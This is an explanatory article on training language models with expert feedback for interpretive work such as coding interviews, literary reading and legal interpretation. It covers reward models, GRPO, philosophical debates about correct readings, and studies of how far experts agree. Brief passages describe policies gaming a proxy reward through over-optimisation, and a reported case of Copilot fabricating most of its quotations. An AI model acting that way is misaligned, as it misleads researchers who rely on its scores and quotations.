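# Reinforcement learning from expert feedback in interpretive tasks

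## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from expert feedback trains a language model to produce more of the kind of output that people who know the field approve of. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn models built to predict text into assistants that follow instructions. In much of that work, the judges are hired annotators without special knowledge. Expert feedback can be any judgement an expert makes of a model's output, whether a comparison, a rating, a comment, an edit or a written criterion.

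Experts matter most in interpretive tasks, where the model has to state what some material means or why it matters, such as what an interviewee's hesitation suggests, how a story's ending changes its opening, or what a clause in a statute covers. Competent readers can defend more than one answer from the material, though not every answer, so nobody can write an answer key for a computer to mark against. People therefore have to supply the training scores, but they only have time to judge a small fraction of the outputs. Much of the method consists of ways to use those judgements to score the rest.

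### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy can give different answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

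Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a cycle in which the training program takes a prompt, samples responses from the policy, gives each one a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual step before this one, the model instead learns to reproduce example answers that people have written. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that such imitation does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly different choice of synonym; a reward can score the two differently.

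The loop can only reinforce what the policy already produces at least occasionally. Clay and colleagues showed this with a toy task that rewarded a model only if its output contained a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned the task after some 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. A graded reward, which gives partial credit for coming closer, could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. In interpretive tasks, too, a reading that the model never proposes earns no reward, however highly an expert would have rated it.

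### Rewards a program can check and rewards that rest on judgement

In mathematics and programming, software can score a model's answers. It compares a final answer with the known solution, verifies a proof, or runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from such verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train models for reasoning after their initial training. These checks determine correctness, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and they still have to decide how much each should count.

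Other tasks have no such checker. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, train models to rewrite search queries, with financial services in mind. It takes a specialist to judge the quality of a rewrite there, which depends on regulatory nuance and the institution's own vocabulary and is a matter of degree. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), rewards learned from people's preferences apply almost anywhere but need human supervision and can be opaque, whereas checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can test. Interpretive tasks require judgement, although a program can still check parts of an answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the source.

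Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert observes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But somebody still has to read the answers, and training produces a great many. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so one pass through the questions requires about 9.2 million scores. At a minute each, grading them by hand would take more than 150,000 hours, and a minute is very little time to grade an interpretation of a long interview. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the same problem with simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They considered it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward, and wanted to reduce the amount of feedback by several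 orders of magnitude.

A model can stand in for the expert during training. A reward model is trained to predict the score or choice a human judge would give. A judge model is a language model that grades outputs in the expert's place, often by following a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback methods, distinguishes optimising a model directly on human feedback from optimising it through a trained feedback model. Training through such a stand-in uses a proxy reward, an easier-to-obtain substitute for the expert's own judgement. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the quality it stands for falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) links it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people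 aim at it.

### Learning a reward from choices

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues chose this format because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores. To turn choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It supposes that every output has a reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

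P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards predict that judges will prefer each output half the time. A reward gap of 1 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the estimated probability that one will beat the other.

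To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add an output layer that returns a single number, and train it on the recorded choices. For each pair, the two scores are used to calculate a probability for the judge's choice, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen output 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Reducing the total penalty makes the scores agree more closely with the choices, and the trained model can then score outputs that nobody has read.

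A reward model trained on comparisons produces a relative scale. Adding ten points to every reward would not change its predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of their human-written reference summaries. A high reward also does not guarantee that an output is sound. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

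The formula is also poor at recording why a choice was close. Suppose half of a panel of experts prefers one reading of a poem and half prefers another. The best-fitting gap between the readings' scores is zero, as it would be if every expert had found them equally good. Christiano and colleagues let their judges mark a pair as equal, which they recorded as an even split, or as impossible to compare, in which case they left it out of the data. This matters little when judges are deciding which of two clips shows a better backflip. But in interpretation, an expert may conclude after careful thought that two readings cannot be ranked, and a single scale cannot represent that judgement.

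### From scores to a changed model

A common way to turn scores into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and takes their average score as the expectation. Each output then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the others:

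advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four readings of the same interview passage receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.141. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the fourth reading more probable and the first less probable, while the middle two don't contribute directly. In the basic version, every token of an output has the same advantage, so a careless sentence in a perceptive reading becomes more or less probable along with the rest.

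Because the calculation uses only rewards within the group, the absolute level of quality doesn't affect the result. Four weak readings and four excellent ones produce the same update if their scores are spaced alike. The overall size of the differences doesn't matter either. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 also give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a gap of a hundredth has as much effect as a gap of two tenths. That does no harm if the hundredth reflects a real difference in quality, but if it comes from a judge model whose scores for the same text vary slightly between runs, the policy learns from noise.

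When all the scores in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if a policy succeeds on one try in ten, a pass-or-fail reward will give identical scores in 43% of groups of eight outputs, nearly always because every output failed. In their own experiments, a graded reward that combined retrieval measures with an expert-derived rubric produced differing scores in 44% of groups, against 6.5% for a binary reward. Work on checkable mathematics can discard the uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

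Many systems add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty lowers the training objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Making an output much more likely than it was under the reference model therefore improves the objective only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where the reward model's predictions are most likely to hold.

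How strong the penalty on policy drift should be depends on how far developers can trust the reward. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* both drop the penalty to encourage exploration, but they deal with mathematics, where a check against a known answer remains valid however far the policy has moved. Bansal and colleagues, whose reward rests partly on a judge model, keep the penalty so that the policy does not drift into degenerate text that scores well on the rubric. Interpretive tasks are much closer to their case than to mathematics.

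### Origins and current practice

The method took its modern form in 2017, in work on tasks other than language. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and trained a reward model on their choices while the policy was learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious formula, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

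Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, collecting about 65,000 comparisons over thousands of annotator hours. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, was preferred to the references 43% of the time. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion.

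None of these projects used subject-matter experts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to agree with the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues screened theirs partly for skill at spotting harmful text. In the Ouyang study, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

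Current systems keep the loop but have changed where the judgement comes from. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores, instead of one that returns only a number. Rubrics guide the training data, the policy itself acts as the judge, and DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference for tasks that cannot be checked. Cost is one reason for the shift. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and reports that many new projects use feedback from AI models instead, though the mix behind the latest models is not public.

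When developers have experts write criteria for a judge model, people make fewer judgements, but each has a wider effect. A mistaken choice in the Reddit data was one of about 65,000, while a badly worded criterion can distort the score of every output it applies to.

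## What makes a task interpretive

Interpretive tasks have more than one admissible answer, meaning an answer that competent experts could defend from the material under some recognised approach. People who write criteria first have to know what sort of question the model is answering, because a criterion that requires the one correct answer works for arithmetic but not for interpreting a poem.

Experts can disagree with an interpretation and still consider it admissible. A historian may think a colleague's reading of a letter is mistaken and still see how the colleague could defend it. But the colleague must be able to point to something in the material and use a kind of argument that some part of the field recognises, such as an argument from a statute's purpose in law or from a poem's metre in criticism.

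### One sentence, three readings

Suppose that a hospital nurse tells an interviewer, "I don't mind the night shifts any more." Earlier in the interview the nurse described asking twice for a transfer to days and then giving up. The nurse also talked about missing breakfast with the children, about liking the quiet on the ward after midnight, and about the blackout blinds and fixed sleeping hours that make the week manageable. At least three readings are admissible:

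- Reading A is resignation. The nurse has stopped objecting because objecting achieved nothing. The abandoned requests support this, and "any more" implies that the nurse used to mind.
- Reading B is ambivalence. "Don't mind" stops well short of approval, and the nurse mentions both a loss and a pleasure.
- Reading C is adaptation. The nurse has found ways to live with night work, such as the blinds and the fixed hours.

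The reading that the nurse loves nights is not admissible, because the nurse says later in the interview that they would welcome a day post tomorrow. The three remaining readings overlap, since a person can be both resigned and well organised, but they lead to different findings. A researcher who chooses resignation will probably write about staff nobody listens to, and one who chooses adaptation will write about how people cope.

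### Disagreements of other kinds

People also disagree about outputs for reasons that have little to do with interpretation. It helps to ask what would settle the matter.

Some questions have one right answer that is hard to check. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) gives the example of whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, and points out that our uncertainty does not imply that there is no right answer. Whether the nurse asked twice for a transfer is the same kind of question, and the hospital's records might settle it. If experts disagree about such a question, some of them are wrong, and a model should be rewarded for getting the fact right.

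A vague instruction can also allow several acceptable outputs. Asked to "sum up the interview", a model might list the topics or tell the nurse's story, and the researcher can clarify which one they want. But all three readings can remain possible even when the researcher asks exactly what the sentence conveys about night work.

People can also disagree about values. Two managers may agree that the nurse is resigned but disagree about whether the hospital should change the rota. The literary theorist E. D. Hirsch (1960) made a similar distinction between understanding and evaluation in *Objective Interpretation*, arguing that nobody can evaluate a text before grasping what it means. The distinction is harder to maintain when an output has to state why something matters, because the writer must assume that some things are worth caring about. Such an output is still interpretive if the material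 limits what it can claim.

Someone who prefers Reading A to Reading C has to support that preference with evidence from the interview, and the argument may fail. Preferences of pure taste, such as whether Reading A should be stated tersely or more fully, need no such support.

### A poem, a statute, a patient and a codebook

William Wordsworth's eight-line poem "A slumber did my spirit seal" is a standard test case in literary theory. The speaker once had no fears for a woman who seemed beyond the reach of time. Now she is dead, "Roll'd round in earth's diurnal course / With rocks and stones and trees". The critic Cleanth Brooks found horror in these lines because the woman is held in the grip of earthly time. F. W. Bateson thought she was more alive than before, because she had become part of the life of nature.

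Bo Pettersson's *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics* traces the debate that followed. In 1967, Hirsch argued that no third reading could absorb both readings. He judged Bateson's more probable because he believed that Wordsworth at that time regarded rocks and trees as deeply alive. Pettersson finds the biographical evidence thin and the date wrong, but still leans towards a qualified version of Bateson's reading, partly because of a passage in "Tintern Abbey", written less than half a year earlier, in which a spirit "rolls through all things". So critics can rank two admissible readings, and one can accept another's ranking while rejecting the reasons for it. Critics can also dispute which readings are admissible. Brian Caraher has defended a reading in which the speaker confesses to murder, which Pettersson grants may look far-fetched at first glance.

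Dworkin gives the example of an unclear statute providing that "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is enough to make a contract sacrilegious. Hardly any of the legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now equally divided on it. Asking them what they meant therefore doesn't help, though asking the person who gave a vague instruction would. Lawyers could defend either answer, but not the claim that the law covers every contract signed in blue ink.

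A clinical case usually raises both factual and interpretive questions. A scan can often settle the factual question of whether a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung. But even after every test result is in, it may remain an open question whether the same patient's long exhaustion after a bereavement is best understood as grief, depression or a mix of both. Even the labels that developers treat as fact can take time to settle. *Zones of (un)certainty*, an interview study of how reference answers for medical AI become stable, identifies different zones of certainty and uncertainty in data annotation.

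Researchers can also turn an interpretive task into something close to a checkable one. In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) had GPT-4 apply nine category labels, or codes, to *New York Times* passages about the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. Human coders had already refined the written definitions until they applied them consistently. GPT-4's agreement with the human reference coding was measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.6 for eight of the nine codes. Some of the gains came from changes in wording. GPT-4 kept misreading a code called "Academic Repute", and performed much better once Dunivin renamed it "Out of the Mouth of Academics". The codes and their definitions already contained most of the interpretive choices. Deciding that reputation among academics deserved a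 code is a different task, and high agreement in applying the code is little evidence of ability at that task.

### One right interpretation or several

The definition above allows several admissible answers, but many philosophers and critics would object that only one of them can be right. The philosopher Michael Krausz, in *Rightness and Reasons* (1993), named this camp singularists and their opponents multiplists. A singularist holds that every object of interpretation has only one ideally admissible interpretation, even if nobody has found it. A multiplist, like Krausz, holds that some objects have more than one. These need not be equally good, since a critic can have inconclusive reasons for preferring one. Singularists typically reply that people who seem to disagree are often interpreting different things. On that view, Reading A might concern the nurse's relations with management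 and Reading C the nurse's daily routine, and each could be the single right answer to its own question.

Hirsch is the best-known defender of a single correct reading in literature, but in *The Aims of Interpretation* he accepts that readers can construe "many disparate complexes of meaning" from one text. Nothing in the text forces them to look for the author's meaning. Hirsch treats that aim as an ethical choice and argues that readers ought to make it, because without a stable object no discipline of interpretation could produce knowledge. Readers who adopt the author's intention as the norm have a single target, though they can never be certain they have hit it. Hirsch separates this meaning from significance, which is the meaning's relation to some larger context, such as another era or another set of values. What the nurse meant by the sentence would be its meaning, and its implications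 for a hospital that is losing staff would be part of its significance.

Hirsch answers critics who deny that anyone can interpret correctly by pointing to one who complained that Hirsch had misinterpreted his writings. That complaint makes sense only if correct interpretation is possible. A critic in *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* replies that Hirsch defends the objectivity of meaning without explaining what that objectivity would consist of. According to Weinsheimer, in *History and the Future of Meaning*, Hirsch's later, revised theory radically reduced the role of the author's mind as the standard of validity.

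Under Hirsch's norm, the nurse's sentence raises a definite question: what did the nurse mean? An interviewer could go back and ask, but the answer would need interpreting too. Many qualitative researchers also want to know what a speaker reveals without meaning to.

In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, Stanley Fish argued that agreement between readers shows the power of an interpretive community, a group with shared habits of reading, and does not prove that the text has a stable meaning. In an earlier essay, *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), he even wrote that his view relieved him of "the obligation to be right" and required him only to be interesting. That would leave an expert grader with little to grade. The version based on communities is less drastic, because members of a community do accept some readings and reject others, but it leaves no neutral position from which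 to say that one community reads better than another.

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument that the law has gaps. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers roller skates, so a judge has to exercise discretion. Dworkin's essay replies to views of this kind. Lawyers treat a contract as either valid or not valid, so on the face of it the Sunday contract must be one or the other. Dworkin thinks a hidden premise, which he calls the demonstrability thesis, most often persuades people otherwise. It holds that if nobody can demonstrate a proposition once all the relevant physical and behavioural facts are known, the proposition cannot be true.

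Dworkin argues against it by describing a literary game about Charles Dickens's novel *David Copperfield*. Players may assert something that Dickens never wrote, for example that David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, if it explains the text better than its denial would. Competent players sometimes disagree, and none can prove the others irrational, but they understand the arguments on both sides well enough to rank them roughly by plausibility. Dworkin concludes that they have reasons for their judgements although they lack proofs, and that law resembles this game. On his account, a legal answer is right if it fits the best justification of the settled law. Guest (2016) notes in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* that the theory depends on there being right answers to most questions of value. Someone who doubts that can still accept that competent players can rank arguments without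 proof, because this claim assumes much less.

This dispute affects how a developer should treat disagreement among experts. If there is one right reading, part of the disagreement is error, and a pooled reward, which merges several people's judgements into one score, may cancel out some of that error. If several readings are admissible, pooling can erase a sound one. If Fish is right, the choice of panel has already decided much of what will count as good. None of these positions provides known correct answers to train on, and even a singularist has only the experts' estimates to work with.

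### Does a reward need a single right answer?

A sceptic might go further and argue that interpretive work gives no basis for rewards at all. The argument runs:

1. Giving one output a higher reward than another is justified only if it is a better answer.
2. One answer can be better than another only by matching the single right answer, or by coming closer to it.
3. Interpretive tasks have no single right answer.
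4. Therefore no difference in reward is justified in an interpretive task.

Singularists reject step 3, but the argument fails even for those who accept that step, because step 2 is false. We can see that resignation is a better reading of the nurse's sentence than a love of nights without knowing whether it is the one right reading. Versions of the same reading can also differ in quality. A version of Reading A that cites the two abandoned requests is better than one that merely asserts that the nurse has given up. Step 2 gets much of its appeal from something like the demonstrability thesis, the idea that nobody can have grounds for preferring an answer that can't be proved right. But the players in Dworkin's game routinely have grounds for preferring answers they can't prove.

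A narrower version of the worry survives for pairs of answers that an expert cannot rank, because treating them as tied leads to a contradiction. Suppose an expert cannot rank a well-argued Reading A against a well-argued Reading C. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to A would tip the balance. Now add one more apt quotation to A and call the result A+. The expert prefers A+ to A but may still be unable to rank A+ against C. If unranked answers had to receive equal rewards, we would have

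r(A) = r(C) and r(A+) = r(C), and therefore r(A+) = r(A),

which contradicts the expert's preference for A+. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It means that any reward consisting of a single number must either ignore a ranking the expert made or invent one the expert declined to make.

An invented ranking affects what a model learns. Suppose a group of four outputs contains two versions of Reading A, scored 0.6, and two of Reading C, scored 0.5. GRPO's group calculation gives each Reading A output an advantage of 1 and each Reading C output an advantage of −1. The update makes Reading C (adaptation) less probable, although no expert judged it worse.

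How often two interpretations are truly unrankable is open to dispute. A singularist can say that the expert was merely unsure, and that another hour with the transcript would have produced a ranking. Dworkin holds that questions with no right answer are extremely rare in a mature legal system, where there is a great deal of settled law for an answer to fit. By the same reasoning, unrankable pairs should be more common in interpreting a single interview, because perhaps an hour of talk provides less material to separate them.

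### The objection from reflexive researchers

Some of the people best placed to supply expert feedback on interviews object to using generative AI to interpret them. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is signed by 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries, including Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis. In this method, a researcher builds themes through repeated reading and treats their own background as part of the analysis. The signatories hold that such work requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so generative AI is a poor fit. They also reject it on grounds of social and environmental justice, and they oppose using it even for the initial labelling of passages. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative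 Research Methods* (2025), a separate position paper, weighs risks against benefits and reaches a similar conclusion.

The objection follows from how these researchers understand their method. Glessmer (2026) quotes Braun and Clarke as rejecting "the notion that coding can ever be accurate", because coding is interpretation from the start. They treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource, whereas other traditions would treat it as bias to remove. *Either you feel bad and stay, or you're smart and leave*, a study of emergency department staff in Stockholm, reports as part of its method that the researcher who did most of the analysis had worked in one of the departments as a medical student, assistant nurse and junior doctor. A former night nurse might likewise hear resignation in "any more" where someone else would not. On this view, a reading always depends on who made it, so readers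 of a study need to know the researcher's background, and a language model has no experience of working on a ward to disclose.

This differs from the sceptical argument about rewards, because someone can believe that some readings are better than others and still think that only a person can vouch for one.

Jowsey also led *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, which tested Microsoft's Copilot on five published datasets. One dataset contained interviews with 12 parents and 21 practitioners about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot found themes only for the parents and fabricated seven of its eight quotations. In reply, De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, attributed these failures to the procedure, which used a single long prompt for the entire dataset and every stage of the analysis. De Paoli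 reran this dataset with GPT-4o, coding one interview at a time and then merging and grouping the codes. This produced themes for both parents and practitioners, and De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample back to the transcripts.

The rerun shows that the failure on this dataset depended heavily on how the researchers used the tool, but it is weaker evidence about interpretation. De Paoli matched the themes to the published ones himself, mostly by their labels, and does not think the system did better than the original analysts. Tracing quotations tests only whether the model copied accurately. Four of the 21 quotations had words missing from the middle, which De Paoli likens to ordinary editing for publication. But a cut can change the meaning of a quotation, since without "any more" the nurse's sentence loses the words that imply a change of attitude.

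De Paoli argues that the objection of principle rests on the wrong question. Following Alan Turing, he would ask whether a person and a model together can produce results close enough to a human analyst's, instead of whether a machine can interpret. Reflexive researchers can fairly respond that "close enough" treats one analyst's reading as a benchmark, which is incompatible with their method.

Other replies concede more and look for ways to divide the work between researchers and models. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the concerns about meaning and reflexivity but thinks they do not justify a categorical ban, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) warns that total rejection could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*,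 Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop they ran for 25 software engineering researchers, who saw gains in speed and scale but wanted continuous human oversight. In *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) hold that researchers construct meaning by engaging with data, and treat a model's output as more material to interpret. They agree that a model has no position of its own in the way a researcher does, but add that its training data may still favour some people's experiences over others'.

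A model's reading can also make researchers reconsider their own. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. The model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, while the human analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so the choice of example is not neutral, but researchers can benefit in this way even if the model understands nothing.

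These replies make a reasonable case for using models to propose readings, but they don't show that a model can do the part of reflexive work in which a researcher answers for an interpretation and explains where it came from. Training on expert feedback doesn't require this ability, since a developer can reward a model for readings that experts could defend without assuming that the model holds any of them. The objection still applies to the data. If a former night nurse and a hospital manager hear the same sentence differently, a record of which reading each preferred is incomplete unless it also includes who they were and how they approached the interview.

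## What expert judgement can tell a model

When a former night nurse compares two readings of the interview and picks resignation over adaptation, the training data record the choice but not the reason for it. The nurse might have preferred the shorter reading, followed instructions telling graders to look for problems with management, or gone along with the rest of the panel, who had already chosen. Or the nurse might have thought that two abandoned transfer requests were stronger evidence than a set of blackout blinds.

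Expert judgement differs from preference, trained annotation and consensus. Weighing the requests against the blinds is expert judgement, which draws on command of the field and can be mistaken. Liking shorter text is a preference, and nobody can be wrong about having one. A grader who follows instructions is doing trained annotation, which applies somebody else's standard, as the annotators of the Reddit summaries did when they learned to agree with the researchers. Consensus is a fact about a group, whose members may agree because they all weighed the same evidence or because they all made the same mistake.

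Experiments published in 2026 give reasons to doubt each of three assumptions that developers usually make when they train models on expert judgement: that experts agree enough for their choices to form a pattern, that experts can say what they are looking for, and that their standards stay stable long enough for a model to learn them.

### How far experts agree

Experts agree most when somebody has already done much of the interpreting. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had two experienced coders sort 150 transcripts by the main need a refugee expressed. The coders chose from nine categories, such as food or physical safety, and shared a codebook with rules for awkward cases. They disagreed on only 5.3% of the transcripts, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.938. But the transcripts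 were synthetic, and the researchers had specified each one's main need before a language model wrote it.

Experts judging research ideas have no such answer to look for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from AI systems. Ten researchers in the field first scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. When two researchers had scored the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

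Low agreement doesn't prove that the experts know nothing. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.53 when p is about 0.62. Each researcher would be right about three times in five, and pooling enough of their votes would usually identify the better proposal. But the calculation treats all disagreement as error, which is exactly what a multiplist would dispute.

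To find out why their researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues had them discuss their scores in pairs and analysed the transcripts. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text, ignorance of earlier work or doubt about how closely a proposal had to answer its prompt. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21% of cases the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and the remaining 19% had other causes. The agreement rate does not separate these causes. A conversation can correct a misreading and an experiment might settle a question of fact, but neither will show how much novelty should count.

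Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. The finished benchmark therefore keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favour the same proposal in an estimated 77% of those pairs. This filtering makes sense for a test, which needs clear cases, but filtering training data the same way would discard the close calls, which may be most of the material in interpretive work.

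### Whether experts can state their criteria

If experts could write down their standards, a developer could give them to the model and collect far fewer judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' descriptions of their own standards help a model reproduce their scores. Nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They rated technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether the proposal met a real need. They then completed a questionnaire about their professional background, their criteria for each dimension and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals.

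The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, give the same scores as each expert. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contained only the proposal and a description of the dimension. Few-shot prompting added some proposals that the expert had already scored, and fine-tuning adjusted the model's parameters using the expert's scores. Model editing makes a small, targeted change to the parameters. Most work on it has aimed to correct single facts, but the researchers used it with text from the questionnaire to insert an expert's way of scoring.

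The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method matched the expert's score exactly. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the editing text included criteria, or criteria and reasons, as well as the expert's background.

| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuning | Editing | With criteria | With criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
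| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |

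No method matched any expert even half the time. Experts also differed greatly in how often the model matched them without any help. It matched Expert A on a third of scores and Expert C on about one in forty. Editing was the best method for Experts E to I, but by less than five points in each case. For Expert D, fine-tuning beat editing by more than 25 points.

Adding the experts' own criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, mostly by small amounts, and raised it only for Expert A. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. But even no difference would be a reason to doubt that a written standard can convey an expert's judgement to a model.

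Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that guides people's judgement but that they can't fully put into words. This fits the results for Experts B and D, where fine-tuning on scores worked much better than any edit that included the expert's own explanations. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

The researchers themselves point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have described a tidier procedure than the one they had followed. The experts could have had reasons they were able to put into words while scoring, then misremembered them.

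The model may also have been too small to apply an abstract rule about competitive advantage, and a technique developed for inserting facts may be a poor way to teach one. Baig and colleagues gave much stronger models the researchers' scoring guide in the prompt, and most of the models improved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from 46% to 60%. This result shows that stated criteria can help a model predict experts' choices. It doesn't show that experts can describe their personal standards, because the guide was a shared standard that the researchers had read before they scored.

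Exact matching is also a harsh measure, because it treats a score one point off as no better than one four points off. Editing cut the share of errors of two points or more from 54.3% to 41.6%, an improvement that exact matching only partly reflects. Lin and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for editing with and without criteria, so the added text may have moved some predictions closer to the expert's score without making them match.

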